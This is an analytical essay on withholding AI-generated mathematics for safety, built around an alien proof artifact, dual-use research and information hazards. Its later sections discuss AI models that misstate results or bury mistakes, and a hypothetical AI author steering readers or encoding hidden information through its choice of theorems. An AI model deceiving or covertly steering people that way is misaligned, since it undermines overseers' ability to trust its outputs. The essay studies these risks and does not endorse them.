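# Whether to Withhold AI-Generated Knowledge for Safety, with an Alien Mathematical Artifact as the Test Case

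## What it means to withhold knowledge

The alien artifact is a thought experiment about knowledge of unknown origin. Explorers find an object that holds many correct mathematical proofs, including proofs of theorems that human mathematicians have failed to prove. Nobody knows who made the object or why. The finders have to decide whether to read it and who else may read it.

AI companies now face a version of that decision. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, noted in August that Anthropic had spent $100,000 having its Claude models look for weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics of encryption. The prompts included the line "we want proper research to find genuinely hard findings", which doesn't name a specific result. In September, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that a model it had begun training on 28 August had resolved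 more than 100 long-standing open problems. The pace surprised the company's mathematicians and started an internal discussion about how to tell the field.

When OpenAI published hundreds of AI proofs on 6 October, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that humans had apparently understood almost none of them yet. People could still know that many were correct. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share with a complete certificate from Lean, a program that checks each logical step of a proof written in a formal language, at 42%. A company can therefore hold a theorem it knows to be true while nobody, inside or outside the company, can say what else the method behind it would make possible.

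### The range of choices

Withholding covers every way of keeping knowledge from the public. From strictest to loosest, the holder of a finding can do the following.

1. Destroy it unread. The finders melt the artifact down before anyone opens it. Nobody can undo this, although rediscovery, meaning that someone else finds the same knowledge independently, may make it pointless.
2. Seal it. The artifact goes into a vault and nobody reads it. A later generation can open the vault, so this choice is fully reversible.
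3. Study it in secret. OpenAI and Anthropic have both made unpublished discoveries about encryption, which, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, led the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, to issue a public warning. The holders can publish later. They cannot make their own staff forget.
4. Give restricted access, so that the full knowledge goes only to vetted people or organisations. A few dozen cleared mathematicians might read the artifact under guard. Widening the circle is easy, and shrinking it achieves little once people have read.
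5. Redact it. Michael Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, published the text of a talk on dangerous technology but cut a passage about specific viruses that could cause pandemics. He can restore the passage at any time, but he cannot recall the rest.
6. Delay it. Someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker first and the public after a set time, an arrangement called coordinated disclosure. The finder can change course until the date arrives.
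7. Prove that one has it without revealing it. Google did this in March 2026 with an improved attack on the encryption behind Bitcoin. The method can come out later, but the announcement is permanent.
8. Publish in full, as OpenAI did in October. Nobody can undo this.

Only the options at the two ends of the list are wholly irreversible, so a holder who is unsure has reason to choose one in between. But sealing a finding or keeping it secret preserves the choice only as long as nobody else discovers or steals it, and the holder usually cannot tell how long that will be.

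Proof of possession is a new way to announce research. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimated that a quantum computer with fewer than half a million physical qubits, its hardware units, could break elliptic curve cryptography in minutes. Earlier estimates were nearly twenty times higher. The team wanted to publish the figure so that owners of vulnerable systems would hurry to replace them, but to withhold the quantum circuits, which are the instructions for the attack. If the team had published only the figure, readers would have had to take Google's word for it, and the team worried that unsupported estimates could themselves damage confidence in a currency.

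Google's researchers used a zero-knowledge proof. Bischoff explains the principle in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*. The holder of a secret exchanges messages with a doubter, and each round gives the doubter more reason to believe that the secret exists, without revealing it. In practice, software carries out the exchange, and the software can be wrong. A team led by the computer scientist Keegan Ryan showed that Google's first version could also "prove" false claims, including an attack that used no Toffoli gates, the logical operations that the attack's circuit needs to compute anything. Google's researchers corrected the software in mid-April.

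### Dual-use research and information hazards

Dual-use research is done for good ends, but others could use its results to do serious harm. Nielsen argues that the category has no natural boundary. Gene therapy, for example, needs viruses that infect human cells and evade the immune system, and anyone who learns to control those properties to help patients can usually use the same control to cause harm. Quantum mechanics underlies semiconductors and much of molecular biology, as well as nuclear weapons. Nielsen concludes that "a deep enough understanding of reality is intrinsically dual use".

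If that is right, the label alone can't determine whether to withhold a particular finding, since it fits nearly all deep knowledge. The decision depends on how much further work it would take to cause harm with the finding, and whether defenders could use it too. Nielsen describes defence as an alternative to guardrails on the technology. For example, nobody made matches safe, but as of 2014 the United States spent more than $300 billion a year on fire safety. He also concedes that discovery can move much faster than the institutions through which societies build defences. This difference in speed is the best general argument for delay.

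The broader term is information hazard, which Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined as a risk arising from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. False information falls outside the definition, so a subtly broken proof in the artifact would be a different kind of danger. Because potential spread is enough, a dangerous finding counts even if no one has shared it. Bostrom catalogued these risks but explicitly did not weigh them against the benefits of information, so calling something an information hazard is not in itself an argument for withholding it.

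Part of his catalogue sorts hazards by how the information is conveyed. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without details. A capable team may need no more guidance than the idea that a fission reaction could drive a bomb, and a demonstration that something works encourages others to try. An attention hazard can arise even when all the information is already public, because a discussion that singles out the most potent methods shortens the search for someone who wants to do harm.

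Redaction works well against data hazards and poorly against ideas. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, once said he knew a way to build a bomb that was so simple he was unwilling to explain it. He gave away no data, but Nielsen reports that his comments, published in a book by John McPhee, stimulated at least two people to work out plausible designs, though getting fissile material remained the obstacle. Google's zero-knowledge proof also hid the circuits but showed every competent rival that an attack needing far fewer computing resources existed. Nielsen cut his own passage in response to an attention hazard. Everything in it was already public, and he saw no good reason to collect it in one place.

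Trying to keep an idea secret can also draw attention to it. Bostrom points out that an adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable and invest more in it. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A public warning like the NSA's carries some of this risk, since attackers can learn from it roughly where to look, but the people who must replace their encryption need to be warned.

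### Findings, models and research

Withholding a finding, withholding the AI model that produced it, and not doing the research can each occur without the others, though disputes over AI results often treat them as one. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI released proofs but kept the model that wrote them in-house, promising to work towards releasing it responsibly. A company could also withhold a dangerous proof while selling access to a model able to find it again, but the proof would stay secret only until a customer asked the right question. Aaronson expects the ability to solve such problems to spread quickly to anyone with a GPT or Claude subscription. If so, withholding a finding while its model is on sale would achieve very little.

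Withholding a finding is different from not doing the research that would produce it. In September, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), an independent body at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outside scientists cannot use. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) also asked them to release any significant results they did produce as soon as possible. The Association for Human Mathematics criticised the October release partly because it thought the work should not have been done: "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done" (AHM, 2026). Aaronson replied that anyone may try to solve a mathematical problem.

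Governments can ask for the same restraint on grounds of safety. *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), citing Axios and Reuters, reported in December that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had paused AI research into cryptography after the Trump administration asked them to. A pause keeps companies from producing more dangerous findings, but they still hold and guard the existing ones, which, by the same account, some intelligence officials fear China could steal.

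### Safety and other reasons

Much of the 2026 argument over AI mathematics had little to do with danger. In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, among the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration that Tao (2026) posted on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They objected that companies rushed to announce solutions without proper write-ups or citations of earlier work, and that mass-produced answers could damage the slow exchange through which students learn and ideas mature. They did not suggest that a theorem might hurt someone. Their complaint about haste is in tension with AGMAI's call for release as soon as possible, though both are based on the value of human understanding.

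Concern about careers is also part of the debate. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), the Oxford mathematician András Juhász admits he fears for his own job and observes that many recent statements conflate such fears with the question of what mathematical research is for. Aaronson says more bluntly that those who want AI kept away from open problems have given no reason why that would serve the public, as opposed to mathematicians' "narrow career interests".

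Companies have their own motives for withholding knowledge. Bostrom's catalogue of information hazards includes the intellectual property hazard, the risk that a rival firm obtains a company's secrets and gains ground. A company can therefore use the term "information hazard" correctly even when nobody outside the company is in danger. A firm seeking prestige may also announce that it has results but withhold the details. AGMAI's recommendations grew out of a survey, with more than 600 replies, about an OpenAI announcement of this form.

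A rough test of whether a finding is being withheld for safety is to ask whether the holder would still withhold it if it could do no harm. If so, the holder has a reason other than safety, though it may still be a good one. A month's delay to credit earlier authors and write a readable proof seems easy to defend, but concern for credit and careers could hardly justify destroying the artifact. A readable proof also matters for safety, because nobody can judge how a proof might be misused if nobody understands it. Aaronson expects practical uses to appear once mathematicians have absorbed the new ideas, or once they leave that task to AI. Harmful uses would presumably appear in the same way.

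### Five questions

Decisions to withhold differ so much in subject and scale that comparing them takes a fixed set of questions.

1. What did the holders keep back: the whole finding, some details, the method, or the fact that it existed?
2. Who decided, and on whose advice?
3. How long did it stay secret?
4. What did the delay buy? The answer should name something that defenders did with the time.
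5. What did it cost, in lost uses, repeated work or lost trust?

Even in a well-documented case such as Google's quantum attack, it can be unclear how long knowledge was withheld. Google withheld the circuits but published the computing resources they require. It made the decision itself after it had, in the words of Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, "engaged with the U.S. government". Bischoff writes that the algorithm stayed secret for only a few days, while André Schrottenloher of the French institute Inria published independently built circuits of matching size about two months after Google's paper. The answer depends on whether a secret ends with the first leak, the first rediscovery or the owner's own release.

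The benefit of the secrecy is even harder to determine. The smaller of Google's two circuits needs up to 1,200 logical qubits, the error-corrected units on which a quantum program runs, and Bischoff puts the record at just under 100 as of July 2026. Nobody could have run the attack in the spring even with the circuits, and the push to replace vulnerable encryption came from the part that Google did publish. The drawbacks were more immediate, because other researchers could not build on the method and, for some weeks, the only public evidence for it was a proof that could also have certified a false claim.

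## The alien artifact: can a correct proof from an unknown author be trusted?

*The Cache* (2026), a short story that computational biologist Keith Robison published on his blog Omics! Omics!, contains the closest known version of the artifact. In the story, several companies scanning the Moon for minerals spot a metal object on the far side at about the same time. They try to keep the discovery secret, but the news leaks, and NASA wins the race to retrieve the object, which contains eight thin metal plates.

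One plate also serves as a dictionary. Gold dots stand for one and platinum dots for zero, and the first rows spell out a sequence of integers. Pythagorean triples come next (whole numbers like 3, 4 and 5, for which 3² + 4² = 5²), and readers use them to work out the symbols for addition and equality. Trigonometry follows, and by then AI experts and cryptographers can decipher more symbols by matching the text against theorems they already know. The plates turn out to contain nearly every known theorem and a large fraction of the open problems under study. Whole tablets cover subjects nobody recognises, but every proof on the plates passes a computer check.

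Robison doesn't argue for sealing or destroying the plates, and none of his characters proposes it. A few academics abandon their fields, one plans to enter a monastery, and others refuse to peek at what they call the "cosmic cheat sheet". Technology companies hire some to find out whether modern cryptography still works. The rest puzzle over why some open questions and a handful of theorems are missing. The characters can't tell whether the makers left out only what they could not prove.

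Suppose the artifact contains several thousand theorems with complete proofs. Every proof passes a proof checker, and many of them settle famous problems. Some of the theorems are about algorithms, which the artifact also includes in full. Nobody knows who made the artifact or why.

Even this much assumes something about the makers. *Would aliens understand lambda calculus*, an essay on a formal language used in computer science, treats both the wish to give a subject foundations and the idea that reason is a form of logic as products of human culture. If that is right, an artifact that fits human axioms is surprising. Either its makers happen to share our idea of proof, or they adapted the text to readers like us. The dictionary plate in Robison's story suggests that its makers at least expected strangers to read it. Someone who writes for strangers has presumably thought about what they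 will do next, so the makers' purpose matters even if every line is true.

### What a proof checker guarantees

At a meeting of the American Mathematical Society in 1903, Frank Nelson Cole multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 on a blackboard and got 2⁶⁷ − 1. Lucas had shown in 1876 that this number was not prime, but had not found its factors. *Collaboration With Our New Robot Overlords* (2026), an editorial in the Canadian Mathematical Society's newsletter, CMS Notes, reports that the arithmetic took Cole an hour and the search for the factors "three years of Sundays". His audience could check the result by following the multiplication, without knowing how he had found the factors or whether he was honest.

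Proof checkers rely on a definition of proof that is about a century old and comes from David Hilbert. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) restates it as a sequence of formal statements in which each one is either an axiom or follows from two earlier ones. If one earlier line is A and another is "A implies B", the next line may be B. The last line is the theorem. A program can check the proof by comparing each line with the lines above it, without interpreting the symbols. The proof checker Lean uses a richer formal language than Hilbert's but works on the same principle. Its small core program, called the kernel, checks every step in the same way whether a student, an AI model or an alien wrote it.

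Mathematicians hardly ever write proofs in a form a computer can check, so the proofs have to be translated. AI now does much of this translation. Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work* describes a start-up that used AI to turn a modern proof into code a computer could verify. The artifact's finders would have to translate alien notation into Lean before they could check anything. If they misread a symbol, the proofs that use it would usually fail. So if thousands of proofs pass, that is good evidence that the symbols were translated correctly, as well as that the theorems are true.

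A correct proof guarantees that the statement follows from the axioms, and this guarantee has two conditions. One is that the axioms do not contradict each other, because anything follows from a contradiction. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so this condition always rests partly on experience. Mathematicians have used the standard axioms for about a century without finding a contradiction, but a new axiom from the artifact would have no such record. Lean can list the axioms a proof depends on, and the finders should read that list before any theorem.

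The kernel must also be free of errors that would let a false proof through. Developers of proof checkers have occasionally had to fix such errors. Honest mathematicians rarely run into them, but a deceptive author who knew the program could search for one. Makers who finished the artifact long before Lean existed could hardly have designed a false proof to exploit its errors. The finders can also run the proofs through several independently written checkers. If the proofs pass, I doubt anyone could reasonably deny that the theorems follow from their axioms.

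### What it leaves open

A checker cannot confirm that a formal statement means what its readers think it means. Lean has conventions that surprise newcomers. For example, it evaluates 2 − 3 in the natural numbers as 0, and any number divided by zero as 0. Because of such conventions, a formal statement can look like a famous conjecture but be much easier to prove. In *The End of Mathematics*, Litt (2026), a mathematician at the University of Toronto, notes that formal versions of results already differ from the English text in ways that readers may miss. He doubts that catching these differences will always take human judgment, and sees no reason why AI models could not do it.

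The formal statement of a human theorem can be compared with at least one informal statement, but for the artifact's unknown subjects there is only the formal text. A proof that passes the checker therefore doesn't show that its finders have understood what its terms mean. In plane projective geometry, for example, every theorem stays true if you swap "point" with "line" and "lies on" with "passes through", so finders who had these words the wrong way round would still see every proof pass. Hilbert reportedly said that one should be able to replace points, lines and planes with tables, chairs and beer glasses.

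Such a mix-up does little harm within pure mathematics, but it matters once somebody builds something. According to *the math and the territory*, a post about AI-written formal mathematics, much of the skill of applied mathematics lies in choosing which assumptions to keep and which to discard. Nobody can tell whether a machine author understood what was relevant to the people who will use the result. For example, a theorem might state that a control system is stable as long as its sensors report without delay. The theorem is true, but an engineer whose sensors lag by half a second could still wreck a machine by relying on it.

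Reading the statements is much less work than reading the proofs. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a company's blog post on an OpenAI release, counts twelve formal statements that a sceptical reader has to examine, compared with 249 pages of text. A file in the release lists each statement and the axioms it depends on. The artifact would have thousands of statements, each built on layers of definitions. A large team could get through the statements in familiar fields, but in unfamiliar fields people might not understand even a correctly translated definition.

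That gap is wider than it sounds to people outside mathematics. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding." Bessis says he never wrote down his own best theorem, because it came to him after he had left academia and founded a start-up, and he expected to be too busy to write a clean proof. The artifact's readers would be in the opposite position, with proofs but, at first, no understanding. They might even have to take a theorem's importance on trust. When OpenAI announced ten solved problems, Borretti could recognise only one as important and relied on mathematicians for the rest (*Mathematics Without Mathematicians*).

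The artifact's algorithms raise a separate problem, because a proof about a program covers only the properties stated in the theorem. A program proven to sort every list correctly may still take a century to finish, or do something else along the way. Nesterov points out that current AI relies on algorithms nobody can understand. A neural network can beat a chess grandmaster, yet no human can read its tables of numbers and explain the insight behind its moves. The artifact might contain a table like that, with a proof that it gives the right answer on a certain class of inputs. Nobody would know what it did with other inputs. The finders can check a proof about a program without running the program, and they should decide separately whether to run it.

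### Choosing which truths to tell

Even if the finders have dealt with all of this, and know that every theorem is true and what it means, the makers could still influence them. The makers picked several thousand theorems out of infinitely many, and people tend to build on results they already have. Whoever picks the theorems therefore has some control over what the readers do next, without lying. For instance, the artifact might hold a complete theory of one way to build computers and nothing about its rivals. Engineers short of time would use the finished theory, along with any weakness that the makers knew about and left out.

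The makers could convey information through their choice of which theorems to include. If they knew 2,000 theorems and included 1,000, they had about 2¹⁹⁹⁴ possible selections, so the choice can carry about 1,994 bits, or roughly 250 characters of plain text. Most theorems also have many valid proofs, and the choice among those adds far more. The makers' ability to steer readers is limited by how well they can predict them, not by how much information they can send. Makers who had never met a human would find it hard to predict more than crude regularities, such as that busy people prefer finished work.

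What the artifact includes and omits is also weak evidence of a plan, because every finite collection leaves things out. Della Corte (2026), in *All the math we will not see*, argues that mathematics grows partly from practical needs, social negotiation and the taste of the time, rather than being an extrapolation from its earlier state. He imagines Babylon in 600 BC with today's AI hardware but only Babylonian and Egyptian mathematics to train on, and doubts that anyone would expect such a system to produce Archimedes' results on floating paraboloids. Makers with a different history would have different favourites, and they would leave out things that humans find obvious, just because the question never came up.

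Some gaps should worry the finders more than others. If a missing theorem is harder than anything in the artifact, the makers probably couldn't prove it. It is odder if they left out a theorem that follows in a few lines from three they included, especially if they covered everything around it. The finders could look for such gaps systematically, fill them, and check what the missing results have in common. If most were defences against techniques that the artifact teaches, an innocent explanation would seem unlikely. This search would not expose a maker who hid the deliberate omissions among many harmless ones.

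Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* recounts Litt's thought experiment about a library that superintelligent AIs have filled with every possible proof. Human mathematicians can read any volume but can never add a new one. Litt thinks mathematicians would be "unbelievably excited, and immediately get to work", because their job is to understand things and that job would remain.

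A complete library would remove the worry about selection in theory but not in practice. Nearly all of its volumes would be worthless, because it would contain endless trivial proofs, such as that 1 + 1 = 2 and that 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Readers would need a catalogue to find anything, and whoever wrote it would have as much influence as the artifact's makers. An AI system that can prove nearly anything on request has the same influence if it also suggests what to ask for.

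The recipients in Robert Sawyer's story "Flashes" (2006) respond very differently. As a CMS Notes editorial summarises it, an alien civilisation beams enormous quantities of information to Earth, some of it too dangerous for humans to have, and mathematicians and physicists fall into despair at suddenly being centuries behind. The quantity alone is enough to cause that reaction, even if the sender is friendly and every statement is true. The editorial is more hopeful, because a laptop now factors Cole's number in a fraction of a second and number theorists have gone on to more interesting problems. But number theorists had decades to adjust, unlike Sawyer's scientists.

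### Rederiving the proofs and forgetting the author

The obvious reply to this suspicion is that a theorem's truth doesn't depend on its author. Humans can read the statement, prove it by their own methods, publish that proof and set aside the original, along with anything its makers hid in its wording or structure. They would also understand the result, which they wouldn't if they had only run a proof checker.

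Reproducing a result independently is more practical than it once was. Litt reports that three groups independently found very similar proofs of Feige's 1/e conjecture, about how often a sum of independent random quantities stays close to its expected value, almost simultaneously. Anthropic's Claude Fable model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a transformation built from polynomials can be undone by another of the same kind. After someone posted the counterexample, an internal OpenAI model reproduced it. Anthropic also reproduced many of OpenAI's recent results.

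Litt tells these stories to complain about wasted effort. He says a duplicate adds little beyond "a few bits of information" that existing models can solve the problem. For the artifact, that information is the difficulty, because people who discard its proofs and rederive its theorems still work on the problems its makers chose, with the great advantage of knowing that an answer exists. A second proof also isn't always independent of the first. Litt remarks that the models and the people using them seem to be solving the same problems, so two AI systems may well share a blind spot.

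The finders could limit the makers' influence by having mathematicians write down the questions they want answered before they know anything about the contents. A small group would then look up only those questions and pass on the answers, or just the fact that an answer exists. The makers could then steer people only through what the answers contained and which questions they left unanswered. This precaution would give up a lot, since nobody would ask about the tablets on unknown subjects, and those may be the most valuable.

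### What the literature on messages from space advises

Astronomers have thought about how to receive knowledge from strangers for longer than AI companies have. In 1989 the International Academy of Astronautics adopted legally non-binding principles for anyone who detects signs of extraterrestrial intelligence. Under these principles, discoverers should verify the signal, tell other observers and the United Nations, announce the find openly and share their data, and nobody should reply before international consultation. The Academy updated the principles in 2010, and a task group it set up in 2022 presented a new draft in October 2024, partly because news and rumour now spread differently.

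The 1989 and 2010 texts include no step at which someone decides whether a message is safe to publish. They restrict what humans send, but not what they read. That makes sense for a bare radio signal, since other observatories have to confirm it and secrecy would only make people suspicious. Under the same principles, thousands of unread proofs and programs from the artifact would go on the internet as soon as someone confirmed that the object was real.

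In *Interstellar Communication. IX. Message Decontamination Is Impossible* (2018), Michael Hippke and John Learned took up the neglected question of whether a message from extraterrestrials can be made safe to read. People can print a short text or a simple picture and look at it, but a complex message needs computers to display and analyse it, and Hippke and Learned argue that no inspection can guarantee such a message is harmless. Isolating it does not give certainty either, because people would still have to deal with the contents. Someone who will accept no risk can only destroy the message. Hippke and Learned instead encourage people to read it, because they judge the danger very small and the possible benefit very large.

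Computability theory supports part of their case. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether its output has a given property, except for properties that all programs share or all lack. This limit applies fully to the artifact's unproved programs but much less to its theorems, so the artifact is easier to vet than an arbitrary message. A proof checker only has to confirm an argument that someone else has supplied, which is much less work than figuring out what an unknown program will do. The finders could also refuse to run any program that lacks a checked proof of the properties they care about, though they would still have to think of the right properties.

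Stanisław Lem's novel *His Master's Voice* (1968) gives less reason for confidence in study itself. Its narrator, the mathematician Peter Hogarth, joins a secret Pentagon project in the Nevada desert to decode a stream of neutrinos that may be a message. The scientists use one fragment to make a strange substance, but they never learn what the message is for, or even whether it is one, and their theories mostly reflect their own habits of mind. Hogarth and a colleague suspect that the work could lead to a weapon and investigate without telling the others, until the idea fails. Holders who study a find in secret usually expect to learn enough to make a better decision later. Lem's scientists learn a good deal, but nothing that would settle the decision.

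### How an AI author differs from an alien one

People built the AI systems that now write proofs, so they can question and change them, which the artifact's finders cannot do with a metal plate. A company can ask its model why it chose a lemma, run it a thousand times on the same problem, and see whether it avoids certain results. If the company dislikes what it finds, it can retrain the model.

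These advantages belong mainly to the company. The first round of First Proof, a project that tests AI on research mathematics, showed this. Scientific American reports that the best public models proved only two of the ten lemmas in the organisers' own trials, while Google and OpenAI between them solved perhaps eight with systems that outsiders could not examine. Google said that no human had intervened, but the organisers could not confirm this. For the second round, they insisted on running the models themselves. A mathematician who reads a proof from an unreleased model knows which company it came from, but can no more question the model than the artifact's finders can question its author.

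Even the company learns less from questioning a model than one might hope. When a model explains why it picked a lemma, the explanation comes from the same model whose motives are in doubt, and no proof checker can verify it. Training shapes a model's aims indirectly, by rewarding some outputs over others, and nobody can yet determine those aims by examining the numbers inside the model. In Scientific American, Litt complains that the models of early 2026 would cite a known result as stronger than it was, or bury a crucial mistake in a tedious calculation. "The models are not very honest," he says. A proof checker catches that kind of dishonesty in a formal proof, but it can't detect dishonesty about the model's purposes.

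AI models' choice of what to prove is easier to explain than the artifact's contents would be, because the models learned from human mathematics and people or companies usually set the problems. The duplicated results that annoy Litt also support this explanation, since rival models with private agendas would presumably not keep choosing the same conjectures. The explanation weakens as people let models choose the problems. Litt observes that a user can already ask OpenAI's Codex to pick the conjectures, resolve them and check the work.

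In one respect, an AI author deserves more suspicion than an alien one. The makers of an ancient artifact knew nothing about the Lean proof checker, universities or what humans find persuasive. An AI model has been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, including proof checkers' source code, so it can predict far better what readers will do with a theorem. If the model had a purpose of its own, it would have enough information about its readers to steer them by choosing which truths to present. But users can ask a rival company's model the same questions and compare what each leaves out, though models trained on much the same texts may leave out the same things.

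## The alien artifact: weighing benefit against misuse

Suppose the artifact's makers were friendly, hid nothing and included a dictionary. Suppose also that every theorem is true and the finders have translated it correctly. Publishing could still do a great deal of damage, because the makers have no say in who reads their work. According to CMS Notes, the aliens in Robert Sawyer's "Flashes" send a way to make weaponisable quantities of antimatter with easily available equipment. It is less obvious how a proof could hurt anyone.

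### From theorem to harm

The English number theorist G. H. Hardy wrote in 1940 that nobody had yet found a warlike purpose for number theory or seemed likely to for many years. Armies now use number theory to encrypt messages. The RSA system, which three researchers at MIT made public in 1977, works because it is easy to multiply two large primes but very hard to recover them from their product.

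A toy RSA key built from the primes 61 and 53 has two public numbers, the product 3,233 and an exponent, 17. Anyone can use them to scramble a message, but unscrambling it takes a third number, 2,753. Someone who knows the primes can easily find this number by computing 60 × 52 = 3,120, then looking for the number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 17 and divided by 3,120. A schoolchild can split 3,233 into its primes, but real keys use products of more than 600 digits, which no ordinary computer can split by any published method. If the artifact contained a fast method, its readers could open private messages and forge the signatures that protect bank transfers and software updates.

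Faster calculation alone creates other dangers. In 1965 James Cooley and John Tukey published the fast Fourier transform, a quick way to break a signal into its frequencies. For a million measurements, the direct method takes about a trillion steps and theirs takes about 20 million. The physicist Richard Garwin had pressed for the work because he wanted to detect Soviet nuclear tests in earthquake records, and engineers have since used the transform in sonar, mobile phones and medical scanners. A similar speed-up in optimisation, the search for the best design among many, would help people design both vaccines and warheads. It could also speed up AI training, which consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers. A method that needed a tenth of the computation would let a company do ten times as much training on the same chips.

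A theorem usually needs more work before anyone can use it to do harm. Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, grades releases from a bare idea through pseudocode and source code to a ready-made product, and notes that the fewer details researchers share, the more skill a misuser needs. For example, a proof that a fast factoring method exists might describe one whose running time grows with the hundredth power of the number of digits, which counts as fast in theory but is far too slow to use. But the artifact contains complete algorithms, so its readers would start halfway up Hagendorff's scale, and AI that writes code has made the remaining steps much easier since 2019.

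The finders also can't judge each theorem separately. Nielsen describes how moderately worrying discoveries can combine into something much worse, and a text by a single civilisation probably contains many results that fit together.

### The case for destroying or sealing it

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are mixed blessings, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He argues that we cannot un-invent a technology, and that we have avoided drawing a black ball so far through luck.

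Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing what almost everyone abhors, and countries cannot reliably solve global problems when vital interests are at stake. There are also a few people who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. By devastation Bostrom means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

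Publishing the artifact would release several thousand discoveries in an afternoon, whereas people have mostly made discoveries a few at a time, with years to get used to each.

Bostrom's main example imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard discovers in 1933 that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. If only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would still be thousands of such people. A theorem is unlikely to be that kind of recipe, but another of Bostrom's examples is closer to mathematics. Nuclear deterrence depends on missile submarines that an enemy can't find. If both sides could track them, each might believe it would survive only by striking first. Finding a submarine largely means picking out a faint signal from noise, so a theorem about signals might be enough to make tracking possible. An attack on encryption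 would fall well short of Bostrom's threshold because people can replace encryption, though the years until they did would be unpleasant.

People could also cause harm by accident. In 1954 the designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb, expected a yield of about six megatons and got fifteen, because they had assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. The artifact's finders would know far less about its contents than these outstanding physicists knew about their own design.

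The precautionary argument rests on the finders' ignorance. If an act may cause irreversible harm, whoever wants to act has to show that it is safe, and the finders cannot do that. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strong versions of this principle rule out every option, because doing nothing also carries risks. His objection fits the artifact unusually well, because melting it down is also irreversible and might destroy the cure for a disease that humans have not encountered yet.

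Bostrom's hypothesis also supports secrecy less than it first seems to. His imaginary Szilard can't persuade colleagues to stay silent without telling them why, which spreads the secret. If the government bans physics, some of the expelled students guess the reason. Staff leak information, spies steal it, and foreign scientists make the discovery themselves. Bostrom considers censorship a stopgap at best. For general protection, he describes much stronger policing and global governance, which he illustrates with a tag around everyone's neck that films its wearer continuously. According to a reader's comment on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the hypothesis, Bostrom says mass surveillance would be necessary if a single malicious act could cause a pandemic that killed billions. The comment corrects critics who treat the tag as his proposal.

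Secrecy can still provide time to prepare. Bostrom argues that even if every dangerous technology arrives eventually, it matters whether the protection comes first. The finders could therefore publish whatever helps defenders and hold back the rest. But he admits that some discoveries may be linked, so that making one leads to others. Theorems are an extreme case, since each proof relies on earlier results and suggests later ones.

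Nielsen prefers to ask how vulnerable the world is, rather than whether it is vulnerable. In 1900 the great powers could cause mayhem but not extinction. By 1960 they could plausibly threaten humanity's existence at enormous expense, and by 2026 bioengineering had plausibly put world-changing destruction within reach of much smaller groups. If vulnerability changes this much, a plate that is too dangerous to open in one century may be safe to open in another, which is a reason to lock it away rather than destroy it.

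### The case for opening it

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1942 that science depends on common ownership of its findings. He reasoned that scientists produce knowledge together, so it belongs to everyone and the discoverer keeps only the credit. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century physicist who left much of his work on electricity unpublished, so others had to rediscover it. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the secret laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, similarly said that secrecy "strikes at the very root of what science is" (quoted in Satyanarayana, 2011, *Dual dual-use research of concern*).

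Merton's reasoning fits the artifact poorly, since no human helped to write it. It fits AI-generated proofs better, because the models learned from centuries of published mathematics. But a norm that is good for science can still harm people outside it. *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* (Douglas, 2014) uses "scientific isolationism" for the view that scientists may make decisions about their work without morally appraising its likely uses. Anyone who rejects that view has to weigh Merton's norm against the likely harm, as Oppenheimer did when he kept the bomb's design secret.

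John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) contains the classic defence of open discussion. The philosopher Philip Kitcher's *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001) sets out its four arguments. People who feel certain may be wrong. A view that is false as a whole may contain some truth. If nobody challenges a belief, people come to hold it as a prejudice. They may also eventually forget what it means.

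The first two arguments give little support for releasing a theorem that has passed a proof checker. Mill's case seems to apply best to the belief behind sealing the artifact, that its contents are too dangerous to release. No proof checker can verify that belief, and critics cannot dispute it without reading the contents, which the seal prevents.

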